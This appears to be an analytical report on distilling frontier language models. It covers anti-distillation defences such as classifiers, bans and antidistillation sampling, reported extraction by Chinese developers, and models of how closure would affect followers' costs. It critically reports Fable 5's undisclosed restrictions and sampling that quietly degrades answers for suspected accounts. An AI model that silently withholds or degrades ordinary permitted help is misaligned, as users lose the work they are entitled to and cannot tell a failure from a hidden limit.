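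According to the Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, Anthropic limits how reasoning data can move between accounts, runs a two-stage classifier that blocks extraction attempts, and penalises persistent offenders with bans, usage caps and bills for blocked requests. The company says it has turned away trillions of tokens of traffic and lost significant revenue as a result. At the $10 per million tokens assumed earlier, each trillion would have brought in $10 million.

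The difference between a 90% cut and a 99% cut matters a great deal to a follower. The table applies both cuts to the earlier estimates of what Alibaba and Moonshot obtained in three months, assuming reasoning made up the same share of all exchanges. For comparison, Olmo 3's fine-tuning set had 20 billion tokens.

| Developer | Tokens, May–July 2026 | After a 90% cut | After a 99% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
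| Alibaba | 1.5–3.8 trillion | 150–380 billion | 15–38 billion |
| Moonshot | 230–575 billion | 23–58 billion | 2.3–5.8 billion |

After a 90% cut, Alibaba and Moonshot could each still collect more data in three months than Olmo 3's whole set. After a 99% cut, Alibaba could still roughly match that set, but Moonshot would get less than a third of it. Both would also keep whatever they had saved before the controls began. Restricting new data hurts a follower most when it wants to learn something that only the newest model can do.

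### What restrictions cost ordinary users

Anthropic says its classifier wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of cases. If that rate applies to requests, the classifier could wrongly flag up to a million of every billion legitimate requests.

The restrictions also burden developers who have done nothing wrong. Claude's reasoning reaches API customers in encrypted form, and their software sends it back with each new message so that Claude can continue from it. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a rule that now makes the request fail if the customer's software has changed the earlier part of the conversation. The rule started with accounts created from 31 August 2026 and covers every account on Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Many programs make such changes for good reasons, such as shortening a long conversation or adding a tool halfway through. Their developers must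 either rewrite the programs or let Claude continue without its earlier reasoning, and losing that reasoning can greatly increase the number of tokens they pay for.

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it limited the model's usefulness for building competing frontier models, including work on pre-training pipelines and chip design. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the company's statement that, unlike its other safeguards, these limits would not be visible to users. A researcher who got a poor answer couldn't know whether the model had failed or Anthropic had restricted it. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" after researchers objected.

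Strict safeguards can also drive customers away. The founder of a company that routes requests among different models told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because its safeguards interrupted them so often. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Anthropic's September update reduced interventions on medical and biology questions by 85%. Those safeguards had nothing to do with distillation, but the same commercial pressure limits how strict any safeguard can be.

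### Answers that make poor training material

A different approach leaves the reasoning visible but changes it so that a student learns less from it. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) is the best-known example. The teacher normally draws its next token $x$ from its own distribution, $p_T(x)$. The method adjusts that distribution:

$$p'(x) \propto p_T(x)\,e^{\lambda \Delta(x)}, \qquad \Delta(x) = \frac{\log p_P(x;\,\theta_P + \varepsilon g) - \log p_P(x;\,\theta_P)}{\varepsilon}$$

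Here $p_P$ is the distribution of a proxy, a small model that stands in for the rival's unknown student, and $\theta_P$ are the proxy's parameters. The vector $g$ is the direction of parameter change that most quickly makes the proxy worse at the tasks the developer wants to protect. The small step size in that direction is $\varepsilon$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the adjustment.

The score $\Delta(x)$ is positive if a slightly worse proxy would be more likely to write the token. Training on a token makes a model more like one that would have written it, so training on tokens with high scores pushes the proxy in the harmful direction. The method makes those tokens more common, which should also harm the rival's student if the student resembles the proxy.

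Suppose a teacher model is halfway through a calculation and has three possible next tokens. Two would continue it correctly and one would introduce a mistake. With $\lambda$ set to 1, the adjustment might work as follows.

| Next token | Teacher's probability | $\Delta(x)$ | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual correct step | 60% | −0.5 | 33.7% |
| Less usual correct step | 39% | 0.5 | 59.5% |
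| Mistake | 1% | 2 | 6.8% |

Most of the change is harmless to the customer, because the teacher still reaches the right answer by a less usual route. But the chance of a mistake has also risen almost sevenfold. A smaller $\lambda$ would give both the customer and the rival better answers. The developer also has to run the proxy twice for every token. The developer could adjust only the answers it sends to suspicious accounts, which would spare most customers, but any customer it wrongly suspected would unknowingly pay for worse answers. Anthropic's apology over Fable 5 suggests that people might object to that.

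### The reported move to GPT-6 Astra

Later in October, The Information cited unnamed people with direct knowledge in reporting that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on outputs from GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, to train their latest models. NDTV's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* names these as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash 1017, an upgraded model released on 17 October. Sources said Anthropic's restrictions had pushed the two companies towards OpenAI, whose defences they considered looser, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*.

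When IBTimes UK published its article, none of the three companies had publicly confirmed the claims about Astra, and no one had released server logs, account records or training data. Moonshot has previously denied developing its models through distillation. "Relied heavily" could mean anything from using a few thousand carefully chosen solutions to using them for most of a fine-tuning set.

OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, about six weeks before DeepSeek's upgrade. That was long enough to collect answers and fine-tune a model on them, but too short for Astra to have had much influence on pre-training. OpenAI dates the campaign it links to Moonshot to 1 July and says it had fully disrupted it by 28 July, according to Hindustan Times' *Chinese AI giants DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*. If OpenAI is right, Moonshot was already using both companies' models before Anthropic's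 August rule, so the rule was not what first led it to OpenAI.

Even if every detail is true, the move shows only that the two companies wanted a frontier teacher, not how much they would lose without one. Suppose Claude would save a follower $20 million, Astra $19 million and the best open-weight teacher $18 million, and access to either closed model costs $500,000. A follower that loses Claude will move to Astra, because Astra leaves it $500,000 better off than the open-weight teacher would. If the open-weight teacher would instead save it nothing, the follower would make the same move, but losing Astra as well would then cost it $18.5 million.

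How much the choice of teacher is likely to matter depends on the task. Interconnects points out that most distillation uses a model to process and refine existing data, and that many APIs can do this, though one tends to be best. For such work, losing access to a preferred teacher probably sets a follower back only a little. It could do much more harm in a field where one company has a clear lead and the follower has no training pipeline of its own.

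### Models that only selected customers could use

A limited release should be a cleaner test than hiding a model's reasoning, because it keeps the whole model away from rivals. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to selected users on 7 April 2026. If rivals need a frontier model as a teacher, open-weight models should take unusually long to match Mythos Preview.

*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous commentator scaling01 (2026), estimated that level at 161 on Epoch AI's index, with a 90% interval from 158 to 166, by converting a score from Anthropic's own version of the index. Kimi K3, the best open-weight model, came out 100 days after the limited release. scaling01 put it at 155.5 on preliminary results and SCSP later put it at 158, so it was still behind by either estimate. But open-weight models usually take about three months to match any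 frontier model, so this isn't yet a sign that the limited release slowed them down.

scaling01 also forecast when Chinese models would reach 161. The trend for all Chinese models gave March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview, and the separate trends for Moonshot and Z.ai gave late December 2026. These dates are sensitive to K3's score. Moonshot's models had been gaining 13.8 points a year, so at that rate a model at 155.5 would need nearly five more months to reach 161, while a model at 158 would need under three and get there in early October. Kimi K3.1 Pro may therefore already be at that level, but people couldn't yet download its parameters at the end of October, and a comparison would need a score for it on the same index.

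The observed date, when it comes, will be hard to interpret because the restriction lasted only nine weeks in practice. Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale on 9 June, so rivals could then use a teacher with about the same general capability as Mythos Preview. Fable 5 has a score of 160 from scaling01, almost the same as the estimate for Mythos Preview.

Computer security might offer a better test. Anthropic kept restricting Mythos 5 after June because of its abilities in that field and in biology, and detected no attempts to distil it. Kimi K3 was far behind at cyberattacks, as one would expect if followers depended on teachers, but Moonshot may have put less work into security. Followers can also make progress without Mythos, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. The Tribune reports that a US government centre judged it the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date, able to build complete exploits.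 Anthropic says Z.ai extracted those abilities from leading American models. If so, the models on general sale were good enough teachers to get it that far.

### The lag of open-weight models

If the restrictions had made replication much harder, open-weight models should now take longer to match the best closed ones. Epoch AI's average estimate of this lag has risen by only about a month since 2025. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found a longer lag on cyber tasks. scaling01's estimates of the lag for Kimi K3 depend heavily on the index used.

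| Measure | Period or model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general capability | Average to October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, general capability | Since January 2026 | About 4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, cyber tasks | 2026 | 4–7 months |
| scaling01, Epoch AI's index | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 4.4–5.3 months |
| scaling01, Artificial Analysis' index | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 1.2–1.6 months |

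The rise in the average lag from three months to four is too small to attribute to any restriction. If individual models' lags typically differ from the average by a month and a half, two averages of four models each would often differ by a month by chance. The timing doesn't fit well either, because the leaders began sharing information in April and Anthropic introduced its strictest controls at the end of August, after the higher average had begun.

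The sudden widening of the gap on Artificial Analysis' index on 28 October isn't evidence of an effect either, because Artificial Analysis changed the index's tests at the same time.

scaling01 tried the reverse approach and looked for the date when large-scale distillation began. Chinese developers' scores on Artificial Analysis' index started rising faster than American ones between August and October 2025, even though the Americans had more chips and better models. Distillation could explain this, but so could developers training for the abilities that the index tests, or the choice to study the two fastest-growing Chinese companies. scaling01 doesn't consider it a good estimate, and it would put the start well after most of the gap on Epoch AI's index had closed.

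Chip controls are the hardest influence to separate from restrictions on teachers. Both affect the same companies, and a shortage of chips delays a developer's models just as a shortage of training data does. American politicians also tend to tighten both together. According to Fudan University, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a package of bills on 22 April 2026 that covered both chip-making equipment and the extraction of capabilities from American models. If the lag grows after such a package becomes law, we won't be able to tell from the lag alone which part caused the increase.

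Training already under way further delays the effect of restrictions. A rule that took effect on 31 August would barely affect a developer that finished pre-training in July and fine-tuned its model on stored data in September, and the first models to show the rule's full effect may not appear until 2027. Followers can also make up for a worse teacher by training a bigger model. Kimi K3 has almost twice as many parameters as DeepSeek-V4, so followers' training costs could be rising even if their lag behind the frontier stays the same.

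When leaders hold back their best models, the published lag can shrink even if followers progress no faster, because the public frontier stops moving. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before its limited release, and scaling01 thinks Kimi K3 seemed to catch up mainly because American companies were keeping their best models to themselves. The lag can shrink this way even though withholding a model does more than any other restriction to deprive rivals of a teacher.

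## Whether the cost curve would flatten if leaders stopped releasing outputs or methods

The partial restrictions so far can't show what full closure would do. Full closure could raise the cost of replication once, after which the cost would keep falling as fast as before. Or it could slow the yearly decline, in which case the harm to followers would grow over time.

### An illustrative model of closure

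Let $C_0$ be the training compute a follower needs today to match a fixed capability level, and $C(t)$ the compute it will need $t$ years from now:

$$C(t) = \frac{C_0}{g^{\,t}}, \qquad g = a \times d$$

Here $g$ is the yearly factor of catch-up progress. The factor $a$ comes from improvements that need no teacher, and $d$ comes from teachers that get better each year.

Suppose first that a teacher always saves the follower the same factor, $M$. A constant saving adds nothing to the yearly fall, so $d$ is 1. Losing the teacher multiplies the compute by $M$ at every date, and a follower with a fixed budget has to wait longer before it can afford the level:

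$$\text{delay} = \frac{\ln M}{\ln g}\ \text{years}$$

If $M$ is 5, the delay is 0.7 years when $g$ is 10 and 1.5 years when $g$ is 3. The cost curve moves up but stays as steep as before. A follower with a growing budget loses less time. If its computing power doubles every year, the delay when $g$ is 10 is about half a year.

Now suppose that part of the yearly fall comes from teachers getting better. After closure, followers keep the teachers they have but can't get better ones, so the yearly factor drops from $g$ to $a$. This is a slope effect. With $g = 10$ and $a = 3$, a tenfold fall takes 2.1 years instead of one. The table sets today's compute at 100 units.

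| Years after closure | No closure | Level effect, M = 5 | Slope effect, a = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 500 | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | 50 | 33 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 11 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 3.7 |

The slope effect adds nothing to followers' costs at first, but after about 16 months it raises them more than the level effect does. Costs still fall over time under either effect. If 100 units are 10²⁵ operations, they cost about $22 million at the chip prices assumed earlier. Two years later, the same capability would cost $220,000 without closure, $1.1 million with the level effect and $2.4 million with the slope effect. The curve would be flat only if $a$ were 1, meaning that nobody could make training more efficient without a better teacher.

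### Which effect is more likely

As with running costs, teachers can speed up the yearly fall only if the saving they provide keeps growing. If $g$ is 10 and $a$ is 3, the saving would reach 37-fold after three years. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate in April 2026, more than three years after ChatGPT's release. Epoch AI guessed that the saving was several-fold and doubted that it was as much as tenfold. If the saving had grown to fivefold at a steady rate over three years, it would have grown 1.7-fold a year. Closure would then reduce $g$ from 10 to about 5.8, and a tenfold fall would take 1.3 years instead of one.

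The plateau in the experiments with rewritten web pages is also evidence for a level effect, at least for older capabilities. If other uses of a teacher have a similar limit, improving a teacher that is already good enough for last year's level won't make it much more useful for reaching that level.

Most published estimates describe a one-time loss. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports one from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank. The leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which by itself should put the Americans 13 months ahead. IFP thinks distillation recovers about half of that lead, or 6.5 months. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* equates this gain to having four times as many chips. The figures fit the delay formula with $M = 4$ and a yearly factor of about 13. But IFP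 had little evidence to calibrate its estimate, mainly results such as DeepSeek's distillation of R1, and a single estimate in months doesn't show whether the benefit is growing.

Other estimates are similar. A separate IFP report says countering distillation could add about 7 months to the American lead, but that figure comes from the US industry, which wants rivals cut off. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft thinks the gap could almost double without distillation, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

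The case for a slope effect rests partly on the steady gap between Chinese and American models. America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* notes that the best Chinese models have stayed a few months behind the best American ones since early 2025, and argues that repeatedly distilling new models and releasing copies explains this better than independent research does. Hindustan Times compares the followers to a water-skier, who can't overtake the boat and slows down when the boat slows down.

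However, a steady lag is weak evidence that followers depend on leaders. Epoch AI attributes the lag's steadiness to a gap in computing power that hasn't changed much. Two groups whose resources grow at the same rate will stay about the same distance apart even if neither learns from the other. The lag has also been less steady over a longer period, with Epoch AI estimating an average of 7 months and a range of 4 to 14.

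A better reason to expect the curve to flatten somewhat is that leaders have changed how they train their models. According to Hindustan Times, American companies now use more than half of their computing for techniques related to reinforcement learning, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A rival that trains on the resulting outputs avoids some of that computing. If this part of training keeps growing, learning from a teacher may save rivals more computing, although they also do their own reinforcement learning.

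ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, may be the closest example of a follower without a teacher. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July 2026 that the company wouldn't use distillation to improve its models, and acknowledged that this was causing it to fall behind. This suggests that doing without a teacher puts a follower at a disadvantage, but the account is a Chinese technology blog's paraphrase and gives no figures. Either a level effect or a slope effect would also make ByteDance fall behind at first. Settling a fixed distance behind its rivals would suggest a level effect, while continuing to lose ground despite similar spending would suggest a slope effect.

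The next year's figures for China as a whole will be harder to interpret, because the United States has tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies while American developers have strengthened their defences against distillation. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the lag could grow from 3–6 months to nine months, but either change could contribute to that growth.

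### Withholding outputs, methods or both

How much closure would set a follower back also depends on the level it wants to reach. Suppose that $g$ is 10 and that a good teacher cuts the compute needed by a fixed factor of five. An open-weight teacher gives the same reduction for levels that open-weight models already match, but a threefold reduction for levels that only closed models have reached. Suppose also that the leaders' newly published methods contribute a factor of 1.5 to each year's tenfold fall in compute. The table shows how long the compute would take to fall to a hundredth of what a follower with the best teacher needs today.

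| What the leaders do | Levels open-weight models already match | Levels only closed models have reached |
|---|---|---|
| Stay open | 2.0 years | 2.0 years |
| Withhold outputs | 2.0 years | 2.2 years |
| Withhold methods | 2.4 years | 2.4 years |
| Withhold both | 2.4 years | 2.7 years |
| Stop pushing the frontier but stay open | 2.0–2.4 years | 2.0–2.4 years |

Withholding outputs wouldn't affect the capability levels that open-weight models already match, because nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded. A company that only wants to use such a capability doesn't have to train a model. Epoch AI finds that open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of 8 points on its index since January 2026, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The leaders still control only that fairly narrow band of capability. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, similarly warns that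 Chinese developers make lasting gains from each generation of American models they distil.

Reasoning traces are also hard to withdraw once released. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a post by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, mentions a recent Microsoft model that learned to reason without other models' traces. The researcher doubts that Microsoft removed all such traces from the training text, since they are now widespread online.

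For levels that only closed models have reached, a follower would lose only the closed teacher's advantage over the best open-weight one, which is why the delay in the table is small. If the open-weight teacher were useless for the task, the hundredfold fall in cost would take 2.7 years instead of 2.2. This could happen in a specialised field such as computer security, where the best open-weight models are further behind.

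The delay would also grow if open-weight teachers stopped improving, and developers often change their minds about releasing model weights. Epoch AI reports that Alibaba has recently moved towards closed releases, while Baidu, another Chinese company, abandoned its commitment to closed models after R1 came out. Even if American leaders closed completely, the quality of the available teachers would therefore still depend on what other developers release.

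Followers could also replace some of the lost outputs by paying Chinese experts to write solutions, though *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* notes that this is slower and more expensive than using a model. If an expert takes an hour to write a solution and charges $100, a starting set of 1,000 solutions costs $100,000, which any company that trains large models can afford. A million solutions would cost $100 million, more than half of what Z.ai spent on research computing in the first half of 2025. Experts could therefore write a starting set but couldn't replace outputs on the scale that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba.

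A chip shortage makes it harder for followers to replace a teacher with their own reinforcement learning. But as IFP points out, small students gain less from a large teacher, so a follower with only enough chips to train small models loses less when cut off than a company with plenty of chips would.

Withholding methods would affect the cost of reaching old capability levels as well as new ones, since more efficient training lowers both. The effect is probably modest while leaders keep selling their models, because they already publish less than they used to and many useful methods don't take a frontier budget to discover. A product on sale also shows that something can be done, which was the most valuable information in the earlier example of ten possible approaches.

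A major new idea could change this. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI and Google, which have far more computing power than most, developed modern Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. If they kept the next such method secret, a follower with a tenth of their computing power might take years to find it, or never find it. A model with a constant yearly rate can't represent this risk, which may be the most serious that closure poses for followers.

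The risk is greatest if leaders withhold both outputs and methods, because followers might not even learn that a new method exists. But complete secrecy is difficult. ChinaTalk lists several ways information could still get out, including spying and conversations at San Francisco parties. It also describes followers buying the same training tasks and datasets as the leaders a few months later, for much less. Suppliers could keep selling these unless the leaders paid for exclusive rights. IFP says that AI companies currently can't stop well-resourced states from stealing their models' parameters. A follower that stole them would have the capability without needing a teacher or the method.

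### If leaders stopped pushing the frontier

If leaders stopped building more capable models but kept selling the ones they had, the cost of the capabilities they had already reached would keep falling. That decline would slow only if leaders also stopped looking for more efficient methods, or if it depended on better teachers. Followers would probably catch up with the leaders' best models, since those models would no longer be improving. To go further, followers would have to work without a stronger model to learn from or proof that their approach would work.

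Leaders are more likely to slow down than to stop. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that people should ask how large the gap between Chinese and American models would be if American companies slowed down, rather than how large it is now. They divide Chinese capabilities into those China produces with its own computing power, talent and data, and those it gets from the United States.

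ChinaTalk expects that a slowdown caused by limits on compute or on automated research would shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it. One reason is that each further step in capability takes several times more compute. IFP estimates that a 16-fold compute advantage gives a 13-month lead, so halving the leaders' compute would shorten their lead by just over three months. Another reason is that followers would have fewer new models to learn from. Both reasons depend on the same uncertain estimates of how capability grows with compute and how much followers gain from teachers.

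Leaders might also stop because frontier development was no longer profitable. Just Security warns that companies that extract capabilities without paying to develop them erode the economic basis of American leadership. There is little sign of this so far, as OpenAI's computing budget is growing. Imitators haven't taken most of the revenue either. According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. Cheap models could still hurt the leaders by forcing them to cut prices.

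### Whether leaders would close

Selling access is a large part of the leaders' business, and even partial restrictions are expensive. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic might give up about 5 to 7% of its revenue because of its new defences. In Interconnects, Lambert argues that if distillation were an extreme risk, companies would offer their models only through their own products. He thinks tough competition could push some to do this, but he doesn't expect any leading developer to risk giving up its API soon.

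Selling only finished products would make it harder to collect outputs in bulk, but it wouldn't hide them. ChinaTalk explains that when Claude works on a program, its edits and commands usually run on the customer's machine, so the customer can record them even if the reasoning is hidden. A rival can then test the code, keep what works and use it for training. This applies to the leader's own programming tool as well as to an API. Lambert notes that Anthropic didn't say in February whether the campaigns it had detected used its API, its chat app or Claude Code, its programming tool.

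Hiding a model's reasoning doesn't completely protect it from imitation. ChinaTalk cites research in which a model learned to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and student models trained on the reconstructions improved dramatically. A developer could fully withhold outputs only by refusing to do useful work for customers it didn't trust.

A leader could instead sell only to selected customers. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon’s AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, proposes giving the US Defense Department exclusive access to models with breakthrough capabilities before their public release. Sequoia Capital's *To Distill, or Not to Distill?* proposes that leaders sell training rights to approved Western and allied companies, possibly with a delay, and audit their use. Approved companies could then legally use a frontier model as a teacher, while everyone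 else would have to wait, find a leak or use an open-weight model.

Delaying releases would mostly postpone the help that followers get. ChinaTalk suggests that if leaders held each model back for another six months, Chinese developers would lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the balance between the best models on each side might hardly change. The delay would matter most to followers trying to match the newest models, since a developer trying to match last year's could use already released models as teachers.

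If only one company withheld its outputs, it would probably lose customers without depriving followers of much. If reports that DeepSeek and Moonshot turned to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra after Anthropic tightened its controls are correct, followers can switch teachers within weeks. The leaders would have to act together, which could create antitrust problems. IFP wants Congress to protect companies from antitrust claims even for sharing information about threats, and a joint refusal to sell would presumably be much riskier.

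Some people also doubt that withholding outputs or methods would help the leaders in the long run. Zhang reportedly told ByteDance's staff that distillation could at best keep closing the gap and would make it difficult to overtake the leaders. Interconnected suggests that letting some distillation continue may help keep a competitor behind. This argument is speculative, since a company can distill and do original research at the same time.

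Leaders' incentive to sell access to their models could weaken as the models become better at research. Epoch AI says leaders can run more copies of the best models to speed up their own research. In April 2026 it thought the gains were perhaps noticeable but not yet game-changing, and expected that to change within a few years. A company with limited chips might then prefer to use its best model for research rather than sell access to it. Followers would lose the model's help with research as well as its outputs for training, and the gap could widen even if the difference in computing power stayed the same. They would still have some help from their own models. MiniMax says that its M2.7 model assisted in its own training, according to CNAS.
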